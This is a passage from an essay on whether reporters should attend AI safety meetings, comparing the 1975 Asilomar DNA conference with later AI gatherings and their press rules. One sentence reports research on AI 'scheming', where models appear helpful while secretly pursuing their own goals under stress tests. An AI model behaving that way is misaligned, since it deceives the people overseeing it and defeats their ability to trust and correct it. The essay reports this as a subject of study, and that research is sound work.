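The participants were also judging their own work. In his 2008 essay, Berg recalled how often scientists admitted the risks in other people's experiments "but not in their own". Pollack acknowledged that he was free to worry about tumour viruses because his career did not depend on the new technique, and that if it had, he would probably have found a reason to stop worrying. Having reporters in the room might embarrass someone who made an obviously self-serving argument, but it would do little about a bias that nearly everyone present shared and most did not notice.

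Krimsky also objected to the limits on the agenda, which excluded subjects such as weapons and commercial uses. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch quotes, says the discussion was "on the means, not the ends". Baltimore and Berg would reply that they could not have reached agreement in four days with those subjects included, and they would probably be right. But their agreement covered only laboratory safety, which limits what it can be evidence for.

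Historians and scientists still judge the week by very different standards. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three ways people remember it. Some see a model of responsible self-government, some a needless disruption of good research, and others an elitist attempt to avoid regulation. A biologist who thinks the rules were unnecessary would not change his mind on learning that the public had admired the decision, and a critic who objects to who made it would care little that the research turned out to be fairly safe.

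Reporters could help outsiders judge how well the scientists had decided, but only for the part of the process they saw. The organising committee had not wanted a vote, because its members expected to lose. The participants voted anyway, and the committee kept editing the draft afterwards. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist from the California Institute of Technology, thought the final report differed "in several significant respects" from the draft he had voted on. Richard Novick wanted the committee to publish his group's long report on plasmids in full, since he felt the summary did not do it justice. According to Krimsky, the committee refused because readers might take it for a minority report. The committee sent its final text to the Academy at the end of April, two months after the reporters had left.

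## How AI safety meetings have used the precedent

People who compare AI with recombinant DNA usually focus on the moratorium or the safety rules and seldom say much about the reporters. In her 2015 case study, Grace used the 1975 conference to examine whether efforts to make AI safe were unrealistically ambitious. She asked how closely the conference resembled those efforts, whether it had succeeded, and what else people trying to reduce risks could learn from it. She took her points of comparison from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about why AI safety work looked unpromising to him. His reasons included that the danger was unlike earlier ones, that few eminent scientists seemed worried, and that people were starting work fifteen years or more before they expected trouble.

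Grace found that the risks from recombinant DNA only partly resembled those from AI. They were probably less novel, and more of the leading researchers in the field took them seriously. She noted in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk.

Under her third question, Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers thought had mattered in 1975, including "media presence", the cooperation of funding bodies, the small size of the field and the film *The Andromeda Strain*. Her two sentences on media presence both rely on Berg's view that the reporters kept the conference from looking secretive. She also writes that the media made up "a large minority" of the participants, although even the organisers' higher count comes to about one in seven. Berg was judging his own arrangement, and Grace did not test his opinion against anyone else's, so her study adds no independent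 evidence for the value of admitting reporters.

### The 2009 panel at Asilomar

AI researchers had already held their own meeting at Asilomar. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members and names 19 of them in a photograph taken at Asilomar on 21–22 February 2009.

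Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, say they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism, since they shared the biologists' aim of acting responsibly and hoped to write a report as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975, for both scientists and the public. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had met during a moratorium to deal with something urgent, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

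Philip Handler thought only specialists could follow the 1975 report, so it is odd to admire it for being digestible. Most people who read about the 1975 debate relied on reporters' accounts. The AI panel met in private, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), and some members first discussed the meeting with other scientists and with interviewers that July. On 15 July, six panel members presented highlights at a conference in Pasadena, in an hour-long session listed in the organisers' programme (IJCAI, 2009). The newspaper's story followed ten days later, and the interim report came out in August.

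Outsiders learned some things from the interviews that the interim report left out. Horvitz told the *Times* that some AI research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory, an idea similar to the physical containment discussed at Asilomar in 1975. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said he had gone in very optimistic and come out wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. The report does not attribute opinions to members by name. It describes "overall skepticism" about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and says some panelists wanted more research to define the idea better. It also suggests telling the public that such radical outcomes are unlikely.

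Selman's slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, describe the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the 1975 conference. He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found outsiders' warnings too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. A reporter in the room could have shown how firmly the members held the panel's view, which would have been useful to know.

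Berg, interviewed for the same *Times* story, urged scientists to engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food, because once it has hardened people "talk right past each other". The story does not quote him criticising the panel for meeting in private.

### The Future of Life Institute's meetings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. It brought people building AI together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. According to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, those attending included Elon Musk and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The post also says the organisers did not make the conference public until it was over, so reporters could not have asked to attend.

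The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) reports that the organisers admitted no media and applied the Chatham House Rule to encourage "candid and constructive discussions". They took the rule to mean that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". This was stricter than the usual rule, which lets participants repeat an argument without naming the speaker. Most speakers posted their talks afterwards, so outsiders can read the prepared talks but not the replies.

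Two years later the institute took a similar group to Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute says it posted only the videos and slides that speakers approved, "honoring the FrieNDA", a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). This meeting was more ambitious. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Before the meeting they collected many views on how to manage AI and tried to distil them into principles. The result was the Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute's page *Asilomar AI Principles* calls formative for many later efforts to govern AI.

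The 2017 meeting's name recalls the 1975 conference, but its public record is quite different. Outsiders can learn what people argued about and what they dropped from the institute's own account and whatever the speakers released. The 1975 organisers also published an account, but readers could check it against Rogers's.

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel, among them church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and supporters of Donald Trump. The meeting's organisers kept the guest list so quiet that people learned who else was coming only when they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies' copy of a story in The Verge, a technology news site. The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute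 released in March.

The secrecy may well have helped the organisers assemble the coalition, since some of these guests might have stayed away if their own supporters had known beforehand who else would be there. But the headline included the word "secret", and readers of the story learned of the declaration as the product of a secret meeting. Berg says he admitted reporters to Asilomar to avoid that impression.

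### Meetings with governments and companies

Asilomar hosted another AI meeting on 8–9 April 2026, on the dangers and uses of AI in the nuclear and biological fields. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), more than 100 experts came, including people from leading AI companies, American national laboratories and several foreign ministries. The centre's announcement mentions the site's history but not reporters or any rule for the press. The centre promises a statement of principles and an agenda for action.

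The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which brings together government officials and outside experts, held a dialogue on 23 July 2026. Participants received Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) beforehand as a briefing guide. According to an editor's note, the forum follows the Chatham House Rule and does not attribute remarks by name.

| Meeting | Who attended | What outsiders could learn, and when | Could they learn who said it? |
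|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, Asilomar, February 2009 | AI researchers | Highlights in July, interim report in August | Only from members who gave interviews or spoke in July |
| Future of Life Institute, San Juan, January 2015 | AI builders and experts from other fields; no media | That the meeting had happened, and most of the talks, once it was over | Only with the speaker's permission |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar, January 2017 | Invited AI researchers and experts from other fields | The principles and approved talks, afterwards | Only with the speaker's approval |
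| Nonproliferation conference, Asilomar, April 2026 | AI companies, national laboratories, foreign ministries, academics | A short summary within a week, with principles to follow | The announcement gives no rule |
| Forum for Cooperation on AI, July 2026 | Officials and outside experts | The briefing guide, and remarks without names | No |

None of these organisers announced terms like those of 1975. Three of the five meetings took place at Asilomar itself.

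### The fiftieth-anniversary summit

The meeting that most closely repeated the 1975 conference was about biotechnology. On 23–26 February 2025, more than 300 people came to Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". AI was one of its five themes, and Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists it first among the topics. Cobb, who took part, says the role of the media in 1975 was one subject of the organisers' preparatory meetings in Houston, Paris and New York.

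Stevens and Newman (2025) described the press rules in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, a few days before the summit opened. They reported that journalists had to register and identify themselves, that the organisers "encouraged" them to publish nothing until the summit ended, and that participants could declare any working discussion off the record. Stevens and Newman are on the board of a group that campaigns on biotechnology, and they plainly disliked the arrangement, but any registered journalist could have contradicted them on such specific points.

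The 2025 terms were looser on timing than those of 1975, when all sixteen reporters had to promise to hold their stories until the conference ended. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) came out on 25 February, a day before the summit ended, though it opens with Capron's memory of the payphone rather than anything from the sessions. The 2025 terms were stricter about naming people because they included an off-the-record option.

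Cobb saw reporters from *Science*, *Nature*, *The Economist*, the *New York Times* and the *New Yorker*. He doubted that any one person could cover the summit as Rogers had covered the 1975 conference, because there was no single debate to follow. Participants moved between parallel sessions and drafted nearly thirty statements, which they called "entreaties". They continued discussing these online for weeks, and the organisers published those that about thirty people endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 are now in the university's library. Cobb thought the most detailed was the one that sets out ways to prevent the misuse of AI in biotechnology.

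This official record is much fuller than the four pages from 1975. But a reporter who spent all four days at Asilomar would have missed the weeks when people settled the wording and decided what to sign. Letting reporters into a meeting does less good when the participants make many of their decisions elsewhere.

The summit's critics cared more about who took part. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported that campaign groups, scientists and academics issued an open statement during the summit, disputing the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions it might reach. Stevens and Newman say the organisers turned away at least one critic who was a practising scientist. Members of the public could visit historical displays in the chapel, and small groups could stand outside the workshop rooms while younger participants told them about the issues. But Cobb met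 critics from Europe and the United States among the participants, so the organisers had not kept out all dissent. Kong, a participant, wrote fondly of the 300 as "our own collective bubble" in *On Trust* (2025).

### Briefing reporters

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI, held a workshop for journalists in Washington on 17 November 2025. Experts spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. FAR.AI's *Journalism Workshop* (2025) states that everything was "on background" by default, so reporters could use what they heard but not name the speaker, though each speaker could choose to go on the record. During meals and breaks, speakers and journalists had to agree on the terms before they talked.

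FAR.AI's *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes the talks. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI presented findings on "scheming", in which a model appears helpful while secretly pursuing its own goals. He said stress tests had produced problematic behaviour in models from across the industry, but that the tests did not resemble ordinary use. Other speakers covered jobs, export controls on computer chips and competition with China.

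Nobody at the workshop was making decisions, so a journalist could learn what OpenAI's researchers had found, but not whether people at the company disagreed about what to do next. The hosts also chose the subjects and speakers, though the list of speakers was fairly broad and included former advisers to both President Biden and President Trump. A workshop like this would be most useful for preparing journalists to cover technical meetings. In 1975 most of the reporters were already specialists, but Rogers had to struggle through genetics textbooks. A political reporter sent to a technical meeting on AI would have the same problem.

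### The revival in autumn 2026

The comparison returned to American public radio in October 2026, after some of the people leading the AI race had called for a slowdown. NPR's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) treated slowing down as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) followed a day later. Both programmes introduced the biologists as people who had paused their research, and press access played no part in the comparison.

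The Asilomar precedent still has some bearing on an AI slowdown. A company that agrees to wait needs to know what its rivals have promised. Reporters at a meeting could publish those promises and name the people who made them, but they could not check whether anyone kept them. Grace found that every laboratory observed the 1974 moratorium although nobody enforced it. But a biologist who broke it could hardly have published the results without colleagues noticing, while a company can train an AI model on its own computers without publishing anything.

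### Whether the 1975 terms would suit AI

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, gave one of the clearest defences of restricting press coverage when it explained its policy for a 2001 members' conference. It said that participants often test positions "they will soon abandon" and would do this far less often if they expected press coverage. It added that remarks on controversial subjects risked being taken out of context, and that many participants spoke for organisations, so readers would mistake their personal views for official ones.

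An embargo deals with the first of these worries fairly well, as it did for the working group on animal viruses in 1975. It does little for people who speak for organisations, which is where AI differs most from the biology of 1975. Most of the biologists worked for universities and could speak for themselves. If an AI company's chief scientist admits to doubts about a product, investors, regulators and opposing lawyers can use the remark just as well after the embargo ends. However, fear can silence people even without the press. Grace cites a claim, based on what Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer said later, that the atmosphere in 1975 made scientists afraid to speak their minds or vote as they believed.

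In 2002, Foresight Institute itself tried the opposite policy, putting its meeting on the record and inviting reporters. It invited only a few so that people who had come mainly to watch would not dilute the discussion.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to exclude the press than they first appear, because a company that wants to protect a training method will not describe it in front of its competitors, whether or not a reporter is listening. The participants in 1975 were colleagues who competed for discoveries, while a meeting of AI companies brings together direct commercial rivals. That rivalry is an obstacle to agreement, though. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees doubts scientists could reach a voluntary consensus like that of 1975 so easily today, because fields are larger, competition is fiercer and commercial pressure is greater. His doubt would apply equally to a closed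 meeting.

Security is a better reason to close a meeting to reporters. If someone explains how an AI model could help a person make a biological weapon, publishing the explanation is dangerous at any time, so an embargo only delays the danger. The 1975 terms didn't need to cover this because Baltimore had ruled weapons off the agenda. Some discussions of weapons can still be open, since reporters can hear about the danger without learning the method. At the FAR.AI workshop, Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, told a room full of journalists that AI models could help unskilled people copy old weapons programmes or obtain known germs.

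Embargoes are also harder to keep today, because anyone in the room can post a remark immediately, and a reporter who had promised to wait would see others publish the story first. But the scientists in 1975 gossiped all week too. If participants are going to leak anyway, keeping reporters out leaves the public with the version told by leakers, who usually have a motive.

People at an AI meeting often have a great deal of money at stake. Stevens and Newman make the same point about biotechnology, drawing on Krimsky's observation that scientists seldom think they are open to the influences that affect public officials. Cobb applies it to AI and is more pessimistic. He thinks it is too late to do much to restrict a technology once large financial interests are involved, and that AI has reached that point. If he is right, admitting reporters would not change what the companies do, but it would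 let the public see who resisted which rules.

The reporters at Asilomar in 1975 never heard about Stanford's patent application. Reporters at an AI meeting would find commercial interests easier to spot, because the companies' products are well known. If a company's scientist argues against a safety test, a reporter can ask what the test would cost the company.

Low public trust gives organisers their own reason to want witnesses. At the New Orleans meeting, the institute's Anthony Aguirre said that 95 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre is an advocate, and people can want regulation without distrusting the companies. But if his figure is even roughly right, few Americans are content to let the industry set its own rules, and rules that companies write in private are unlikely to reassure them.

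Organisers could close the sessions on weapons and open the rest, but someone would have to decide which sessions were sensitive. If the companies decided, they could cite security to close a discussion that was merely embarrassing. The 2025 summit's rule, as Stevens and Newman describe it, would also have allowed this, because it let any working discussion go off the record.
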